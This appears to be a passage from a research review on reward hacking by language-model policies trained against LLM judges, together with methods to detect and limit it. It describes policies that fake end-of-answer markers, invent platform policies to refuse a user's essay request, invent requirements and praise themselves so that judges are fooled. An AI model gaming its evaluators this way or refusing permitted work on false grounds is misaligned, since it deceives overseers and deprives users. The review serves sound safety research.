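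Single examples are hard to interpret. For instance, a judge that favors ornate language would have rewarded the whale vertebrae in Writing-RL's poem whether or not they suited the poem.

### An experiment with a gold-standard judge

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, repeated the gold-standard design with language models as judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded answers to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9. The team used about 164,000 of these graded answers to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 models as reward judges. They trained two kinds:

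- **Non-reasoning judges**, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the grade directly.
- **Reasoning judges**, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its grade. They then trained with GRPO, earning a reward of $1 - (\hat{s}-s)^2/81$ for a grade $\hat{s}$ when the gold standard's grade was $s$. This stage mainly reduced badly formatted replies, from 5–10% to below 1%.

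Each judge then supplied the rewards for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The policies trained for up to 1,200 steps and wrote answers of at most 2,048 tokens. Both the reward judge and the gold standard periodically graded the policies' answers to 1,000 test instructions.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the maximum grade of 9 from their own judge. Their grades from the gold standard rose at first and then fell. This happened with all three policies and every size of judge. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, in line with the pattern Gao and colleagues found.

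Liu and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the decline. First, they added a KL penalty to training with the 14-billion-parameter judge. They tried strengths of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the Llama policy exploited the judge at every one. The lowest strength matches the coefficient in Writing-RL, though the two set-ups scale their rewards differently. Second, they had the gold standard write criteria for each instruction, and gave these to the judge during its training and when it graded the policies. The judge then agreed with the gold standard more often, but the policies still learned to exploit the judge.

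Agreement with the gold standard turned out to be a poor guide to what happened in training. The figures below use Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance:

| Reward judge | Agreement | Policies' grades from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Stay low or fall |
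| 8B, imitating short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Show severe reward hacking |
| 8B, imitating medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below those with long reasoning |
| 4B, imitating long reasoning | 85.9 | Rise throughout |
| 8B, imitating long reasoning (about 982 tokens) | 89.3 | Rise throughout |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, yet training with them produced opposite results. A test on a fixed set of texts measures how a judge handles ordinary writing, but during training the policy produces texts that such a test doesn't contain. The test that Lei and colleagues used to choose Qwen-Plus therefore doesn't show how reliable Qwen-Plus remains when a policy is trained to win its comparisons.

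The judge's size also mattered. Policies trained with a reasoning judge of only 1.7 billion parameters still got worse over time, though less than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

### A gold standard that fails

Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the rising grades in the last two rows and found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold standard. The grades rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster, as one would expect if a rare strategy had begun to spread.

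After 1,100 training steps with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a Llama policy was given a user's request for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The model refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade such essays. It then wrote a false end-of-answer marker, followed by a favourable assessment of its own refusal and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The gold standard treated the invented policy as real and gave the answer a high grade. The researchers found the same strategy in more than 100 answers they inspected.

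The judges already had instructions to treat everything between two markers as part of the answer and to give a very low grade to any text crafted to obtain a high one. Liu and colleagues rewrote these instructions several times, adding rules against this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

Policies trained with reasoning judges scored much higher by the gold standard, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a policy is more useful. A person who asks for an essay is worse off with a refusal than with a mediocre essay.

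The outcomes differed because some judges were trained to imitate the gold standard's reasoning, since reasoning judges trained by GRPO alone led to the usual decline. Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical. Another possible explanation is that the small judges also learned the gold standard's blind spots. Exploits that worked on the small judges would then work on the gold standard too, and the rising gold grades would be inflated, much as related judges inflate scores in preference leakage.

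The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in training the judges, so inherited blind spots can't be the whole explanation. With GPT-4.1 as the evaluation judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, so they may share some weaknesses. The strategy was less effective for the two Qwen policies and on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the Llama policy scored only 39.1%.

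### Pairwise judges in the same experiment

All of these judges graded single answers. Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with judges that compared two answers, which is closer to the method used for long-form writing. They trained two judges from the same 8-billion-parameter model, one with reasoning and one without, on pairs in which the gold standard had labelled the better answer. Training raised accuracy from 79.8% to 90.0% without reasoning and from 85.0% to 94.8% with it.

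The policy, again based on Llama-3.1-8B, wrote several answers to each instruction, and each answer's reward was its win rate against the others. Training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware, so the team did not run larger experiments. They tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

The pattern was the same as before. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge won more and more comparisons according to that judge, but did badly according to the gold standard. The policy trained with the reasoning judge did well with both. It also came close to o3 on Arena-Hard-V2. The benchmark has an optional correction for style, meaning features such as length and formatting, so each cell gives the score with the correction and then without it:

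| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 / 89.3 | 86.8 / 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 / 99.2 | 86.2 / 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 / 85.6 | 39.1 / 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 / 85.9 | 48.5 / 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 / 88.8 | 55.9 / 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 / 31.8 | 8.2 / 8.7 |

The creative-writing score of 90.8% has a margin of error of about two points, so it can't be distinguished from o3's. A related Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 36.4%. The style correction lowered the policy's score by more than 8 points but left it near the top, so length and formatting explain only a small part of its success.

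Liu and colleagues found three kinds of manipulation in its answers:

- **False end markers.** The policy inserts phrases suggesting that the text or file has ended, many times over. These try to change how the judge reads whatever follows.
- **Invented requirements.** The policy restates the user's request with extra demands that its own answer happens to meet.
- **Self-praise.** The policy repeatedly claims that its answer is of high quality.

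Inventing requirements works particularly well against a pairwise judge. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as part of the user's request, so the other answer seemed to have ignored much of the task. For example, if the user asked for a lighthouse story, the policy could add that the story must mention a brass compass and a letter from a sister, then include both. A competing story would lose for leaving them out, even though the user never asked for them.

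This may explain why the pairwise policy scored 47 points higher than the pointwise policy on hard prompts. Arena-Hard-V2 also works by comparing responses, so a policy that has learned to make its opponent look worse has an advantage there. However, the pairwise policy trained with a judge twice as large, and the team trained only one pairwise policy, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the two methods compare.

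### Does comparing texts prevent exploitation?

Before these results, Jia and colleagues had concluded from Writing-Zero that pairwise training resists reward hacking. During training, Writing-Zero's scores on their test were higher and steadier than those of the policy trained with an ordinary reward model, which ended up writing gibberish.

The two policies clearly differ, but the cause is uncertain because they were trained with different reward models and different algorithms. The benefit could also come from the critique the pairwise judge writes rather than from the comparison. Accuracy can't explain why this judge was harder to exploit, since the ordinary reward model was more accurate on creative texts.

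The starting model also seems to matter. Jia and colleagues report gibberish only from the policy that began as a base model. When they started from their SFT model, training with the ordinary reward model reached 3.69 on their test and pairwise training reached 3.93. This gap is much smaller than the one between 2.83 and 3.84, and human readers barely distinguished the two models.

Wei and colleagues argue that choosing between two texts is closer to how people judge than giving a grade such as 8 out of 10, which is ambiguous without something to compare it with. They add that comparison reduces the reward hacking common with numeric reward models, such as a bias towards wordy texts. Yet they observed that policies in reinforcement learning often make short texts too long and long texts too short. They added penalties to correct this, so their results can't show what comparison alone would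 have prevented.

Pairwise comparison probably gives only limited protection against a policy exploiting the judge. A judge that overvalues explanations appended to a story can do so as easily when it compares two stories as when it grades one. Comparison removes the effect of this bias only when both stories have the feature that the judge overvalues to the same degree.

The pressure to exaggerate also depends on what the judge compares a draft with. If the judge compares it with a prepared reference text, the most it can get is a win. Once a short note is enough to win every time, a longer note brings no further reward, and the pressure stops until the program introduces a harder reference. If the judge compares drafts with one another, the draft with the longest note can always beat the rest, so the pressure continues. This suggests that Writing-RL's design is somewhat safer than those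 of Jia et al. and Liu et al., but no experiment has compared them on this point.

BRPO's filter was partly meant to stop the policy from learning surface patterns that the judge overrates, but it does little against a rare exploit. Suppose that one draft in a group of 16 contains a note that always makes the judge prefer it. If this draft becomes the reference, the other 15 lose, every draft gets −1, and the program discards the group. If another draft becomes the reference, the draft with the note wins and gets +1. The filter therefore removes the only case in which the program would have penalised that draft.

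The pairwise experiment by Liu and colleagues is the strongest evidence against the general claim that pairwise judges resist exploitation. Their non-reasoning judge compared texts with 90% accuracy, yet training with it still led to severe reward hacking. Their reasoning judge was even more accurate, and the policy trained with it could deceive two much stronger models. Pairwise comparison may still reduce particular faults, such as the long explanations Jia and colleagues measured, but it doesn't make a judge safe to optimise against without limit.

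Run length may explain part of the disagreement. In the pointwise experiments, the successful strategy took 700 to 1,000 steps to spread, so a study that stopped at step 400 would have missed it. The runs differ even more in drafts than in steps. A run of 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 drafts per batch produces more than 1.2 million drafts, almost 100 times as many as Writing-RL. A policy in a shorter run has far fewer chances to discover a rare trick.

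The judges also had different criteria. Jia and colleagues trained theirs on human preferences about writing, while the other study's judges had instructions to value exact compliance above all and also to consider harmlessness. A policy can exploit those instructions by inventing requirements and falsely claiming that a request is forbidden. A judge that evaluates plot or warmth might be harder to fool this way, although the manipulation worked on creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1's default instructions also mention creativity.

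The teams used different methods to detect exploitation. Jia and colleagues measured two known faults and had people read Writing-R1's texts. Those readers would have noticed if Writing-R1 had refused to write or filled its answers with false end markers, so it can't have ended up like the Llama policies. But the readers did not compare Writing-Zero's texts. Liu and colleagues discovered the manipulation only by reading the answers. If they had relied on the gold standard and Arena-Hard-V2, they would have reported a success.

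Writing-RL's small human comparison makes crude manipulation of the judge unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a milder form, such as a drift towards ornate prose, because ornate prose can impress human readers as well as LLM judges.

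## Detecting and limiting exploitation

A training team can look for exploitable flaws before training, reduce the reward for exploiting them during training, and test for them before trusting the result. Researchers have tried all three kinds of safeguard, mostly on mathematics and medical questions. Some worked well on those tasks, but averaging several judges did not prevent reward hacking.

### Auditing the judge and the policy together

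A flaw in the judge matters only if the policy writes something that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore predict the first exploit from two rates. Propensity, $\hat{p}$, is the share of the policy's answers that show a certain pattern before reinforcement learning. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of such answers that the judge wrongly accepts. If the policy writes $N$ answers per training step, the pattern's exposure is

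$$N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR},$$

which is the number of undeserved rewards it can expect to earn per step at the start of training.

The Columbia team tested this on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, where a judge compares the policy's answer with the correct one. Some judges accept a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is right. The team listed 14 such patterns and trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters in 36 GRPO runs against seven judges. The policy almost never produced the patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the team planted them in its SFT data, where each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. In the three runs without planted patterns, the policy did not exploit the judge.

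In all 12 runs where the policy exploited its judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone identified that pattern in only 6 of the 12 runs, and propensity alone in 2.

A later run with two planted patterns shows how the calculation works. The policy wrote 256 answers per step:

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
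| Claims that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 |
| Explains that the answer is correct without any working | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 |

The second pattern fooled the judge more often, but the policy produced the first pattern far more often and began exploiting it earlier, at step 60. Lyu and colleagues had predicted step 82, with a range of 44 to 153. In all six of their tests of this kind, exposure correctly identified which pattern the policy would exploit first.

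Choosing the most accurate judge would not have limited exploitation. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model from which developers had made that judge was less accurate, at 93.3%, but the policy exploited it in only one of three runs. Liu and colleagues also found that a judge's agreement with their gold standard did not match its reliability in training.

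Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had initially solved once or twice in eight attempts. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of its early answers to these problems, compared with about two-thirds on easy ones. GRPO gives rare rewards more weight, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem that it had on an easy one.

### What exposure means for a story

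These results come from short answers, one small policy and flaws the researchers planted. Long-form writing also has no answer key, so "wrongly accepts" has to be redefined. When a draft must beat a reference text, a false positive would be a case where the judge prefers the draft but careful human readers would prefer the reference.

A team could estimate the effect of one feature more cheaply. For the closing note that praises the lighthouse story, it could take a sample of drafts, add a note to each, and have the judge compare both versions with the same reference text. The increase in the win rate is what the note earns. With the figures from the earlier example (20 percentage points, and a note in 1% of drafts), notes in a batch of 32 drafts would earn

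$$32 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.064$$

undeserved wins, or about 26 over 400 batches. In the mathematics runs, a pattern collected between 234 and 804 rewards before its exploitation became measurable, so this note would probably stay rare. If SFT had left a note in a quarter of the drafts, the total would be 640. That is a realistic possibility, since explanations made up 10% of the text from the SFT model that Jia and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because the thresholds come from a different task and algorithm, but it shows why the SFT data deserve an audit too.

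A reference text that the policy rarely beats is like a hard problem. If PPO's value model predicts a 20% chance of winning, a win has an advantage of 0.8 at that point, compared with 0.3 if the prediction is 70%. With strong references, training therefore reinforces each undeserved win more. Strong references may also make such wins rarer, because a note that is enough to beat a mediocre story may not be enough to beat a good one. An audit should use the same reference texts as the training, and the team should repeat it when those texts change.

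The main weakness of such an audit is that it can miss rare patterns. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 sampled drafts, its true rate is probably below 0.075%. The pattern could still appear in up to about ten drafts in a run the size of Writing-RL and about 900 in a run of 1.2 million, so a clean audit is more reassuring for a short run. The audit also covers only the patterns that someone thought to look for, and few people would have listed a refusal that cites an invented platform policy.

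Researchers can also plant biases in the judge instead of patterns in the policy, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes one such experiment with eight planted biases. Policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit.

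### Restraining the update

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different restraint from the KL penalty. They argue that exploits are often narrow peaks in the reward. A judge may give top marks to one odd arrangement of brackets, for example, but not to a slightly different one. Gradient regularization steers the policy towards broad peaks, where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the reward. It maximises

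$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $\nabla_\theta J$ its gradient and $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty. The slopes of a narrow peak are steep, so the penalty is high there.

The program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in that direction and calculates the gradient again with the same texts. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the update. In one experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the texts.

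The team tested both restraints on grade-school arithmetic. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, saw the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. Without a restraint, the policies learned to fool it with extra brackets and HTML tags. These are the shares of test problems that the policies actually solved:

| Policy | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
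|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty and gradient regularization both prevented the larger policy's collapse, and gradient regularization worked better for both policies. The KL penalty's benefit for the smaller policy is uncertain, because results without either restraint varied by almost four points between runs. The gradient also grew as reward hacking began, so a team could track its size as a warning sign.

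Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a KL penalty failed at all four strengths they tried on general text. One likely reason is the kind of exploit. The starting model would rarely write strings of stray brackets and tags, so a KL penalty makes them expensive. A note in ordinary prose is cheap. Suppose training raises the chance that a story ends with a note from 1% to 99%, and the wording of the note stays as probable as before. With the coefficient in Writing-RL, a story with a note then pays an extra penalty of

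$$0.001 \times \ln 99 \approx 0.005,$$

while the note adds 0.2 to the average reward. A coefficient of 0.1 would hold the share of stories with notes to about 7%. But it would also turn the penalty of 0.25 in the earlier 5,000-token example into 25, when a win earns only 1. A penalty strong enough to stop the note would stop nearly all useful learning as well.

The arithmetic judge was also given the correct answer, so solving the problem correctly reliably earned a high grade. A story judge has no correct answer to check against, so once a policy stops improving its plots, flattering the judge may be an easier way to raise its reward.

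Gradient regularization might also be less effective on stories. If a judge favours ornate prose, many ornate texts will win, so the exploit could be a broad peak in the reward rather than a narrow one. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization could then encourage reward hacking and that the size of the gradient would be misleading. In a test on general instructions, their 3-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. However, GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results, so a preference shared by the reward model and the judge could have raised these scores. All of these experiments used a variant of GRPO, so they are weak evidence for PPO on long texts.

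### Rules and prohibitions

A program can check for some faults without using the judge, as LongWriter-Zero does with its length range and repetition penalty. Persuasive wording can't change the result of a word count. A rule can also override the judge's verdict, so that a draft with the same paragraph three times loses even if the judge prefers it.

Moonshot AI combined several checks against exploitation when it trained Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), code checks whether responses follow instructions about length and style, and a separate check looks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Each type of task also has a maximum length. The training program cuts off and penalises longer responses, which removes the incentive to pad beyond the limit but not below it.

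To discourage invention in reports that draw on sources, *AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit, caps the judge's score at 0.2 if a response shares no vocabulary with the documents the model retrieved. This would catch a fluent answer on the wrong subject, but a report that borrows a few terms and invents the rest would avoid the cap.

Blocking one exploit can lead the policy to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that fooled the judge most often, and the first exploit stayed the same. A team that adds a rule should therefore audit again.

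A team can tell the judge to count self-praise as a fault, since no simple program can recognise every form of it. During Kimi K2's training, the model compared its own responses in pairs, using written criteria that included a set meant to eliminate reward hacking. DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, summarises that set as no initial praise and no justification. The rule against initial praise probably refers to flattering the user. If the rule against justification covers explanations of why a response is good, it addresses the self-praise that Jia and colleagues measured in creative writing.

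It is unclear how much these prohibitions helped. Kimi K2 won 85.0% of comparisons on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, well above the other models in its report, but the Llama policies that manipulated their judges scored higher on the same prompts. Liu and colleagues added instructions against a particular trick without success. A prohibition therefore works only if the judge can recognise the fault.

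Most criteria reward what a text contains, and few penalize what it should avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined criteria for medical and science questions and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things that should be present. A policy can satisfy such criteria by adding material. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) tries to correct the imbalance by having a model write prohibitions based on faults in the policy's own answers. This could catch a habit nobody foresaw, if the model writing the prohibitions identifies it as a fault.

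### Several judges instead of one

If judges have different weaknesses, an exploit that works on one should fail on the others. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this idea on grade-school arithmetic. They asked each judge whether an answer was correct and rewarded the policy according to the probability the judge gave to "Yes". When the policy was its own judge, accuracy rose above 90%, then fell sharply as training continued, while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and call it the only logical conclusion.

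The team then averaged the rewards from four judges, namely the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had found formulas that most of the judges accepted. Averaging therefore protects against one judge's random errors and peculiarities, but not against a weakness the judges share. Requiring all four to agree would be stricter, but it would not stop a formula that all four accept.

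Different judges seem to share some weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a much stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

Another option is to vary the judge's prompt. AgentTune chooses a prompt at random for each call, so that the policy cannot adapt to a single wording. This should help against exploits that depend on a particular phrase in the prompt, but it would do little against a bias that the judge has under any wording, such as a bias toward ornate prose.

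In the arithmetic experiment, occasionally showing the judge the correct answer worked better than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10% of the judge's prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined slightly. The nearest equivalent for stories would be to have people judge a small share of each batch, but readers would have to be available throughout training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports reward hacking through self-praise and, to limit this, uses a rule-based check for part of the reward. For writing, rules could check length and format but not quality.

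### Deciding when to stop

The training judge's reward usually keeps rising, so it cannot show when to stop training. A held-out judge, which comes from another model family and takes no part in training, can provide a second score for comparison. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both judges grade the policy every 20 steps and looks for a widening gap between their scores. A constant gap may mean only that one judge is stricter. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the held-out judge's levels off, the policy is probably learning something that only the training judge rewards.

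Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that three held-out judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) all rejected. With the weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The same method would work for pairwise verdicts, by measuring the share of new wins for which every held-out judge prefers the reference text. Some new wins are always random errors, so the starting share means little, but a steady rise suggests exploitation.

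Quality also fell on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Choosing the step-200 version would have avoided this loss, and Writing-RL's tests every 50 steps would allow the same kind of choice. A team that uses a held-out judge to choose the version should use a different judge for the final evaluation, because the first judge's score for the chosen version will tend to be too high.

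A cheaper signal needs no second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the policy the criteria for each question, had it write ten answers, and measured how probable those answers would have been without the criteria. If $o$ is such an answer, $x$ the question and $C$ the criteria, the signal is the average per token of

$$\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, C).$$

It is usually negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the criteria. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the held-out judges' highest score. Writing-RL has criteria for its instructions, so a team could also calculate it for stories.

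Neither method detects bad criteria. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end, and three held-out judges using the criteria preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the criteria, the same judges preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. Held-out judges should therefore also compare whole texts without seeing the training criteria.

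### Checking the finished policy

A held-out judge will catch exploits that depend on the training judge's peculiarities, but the Llama policies' invented rules also worked on GPT-4.1, and the WritingBench critic gave unreadable prose a high score. Using more held-out judges reduces the risk of missing an exploit but doesn't remove it.

To test for padding, the team can compare texts of similar length. Suppose the trained policy's stories beat the starting model's 65% of the time overall, but only 52% of the time when the two stories differ in length by less than 10%. Most of the apparent improvement would then come from length. If the trained policy nearly always writes more, few pairs will be this close in length, and the team can instead ask both models for a fixed number of words. This check can be unfair to a report that is longer because it covers more. It also misses exploits that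 add little length. For example, the manipulative pairwise policy scored level with o3 on Arena-Hard-V2 even after the benchmark's correction for length and formatting.

Blind human reading detects the widest range of exploits. Readers see two texts in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. They also see the full original instruction, so that they can notice requirements the policy has invented. The drafts should be a random sample, because a hand-picked selection can miss a habit that appears in one story out of ten. If 5% of drafts contain a trick, a reader needs about 60 drafts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 1% do, the reader needs about 300.

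Human readers would catch refusals, gibberish, false end markers and self-praising notes. Liu and colleagues and Rentschler and Roberts both discovered what their policies were doing by reading the outputs. Readers are less likely to catch invented facts in a report unless they check the sources, and they may share a judge's weakness for impressive-sounding prose. Asking them to explain in plain words what a striking passage means could reveal some cases of this.

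An automated reader could extend the search to many more drafts. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in the experiment with eight planted biases, an AI agent with no information about the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the judge. Planted biases may be easier to spot than natural ones, and a policy's text might mislead the agent, which is itself a language model, so people should still read some of the drafts it passes.
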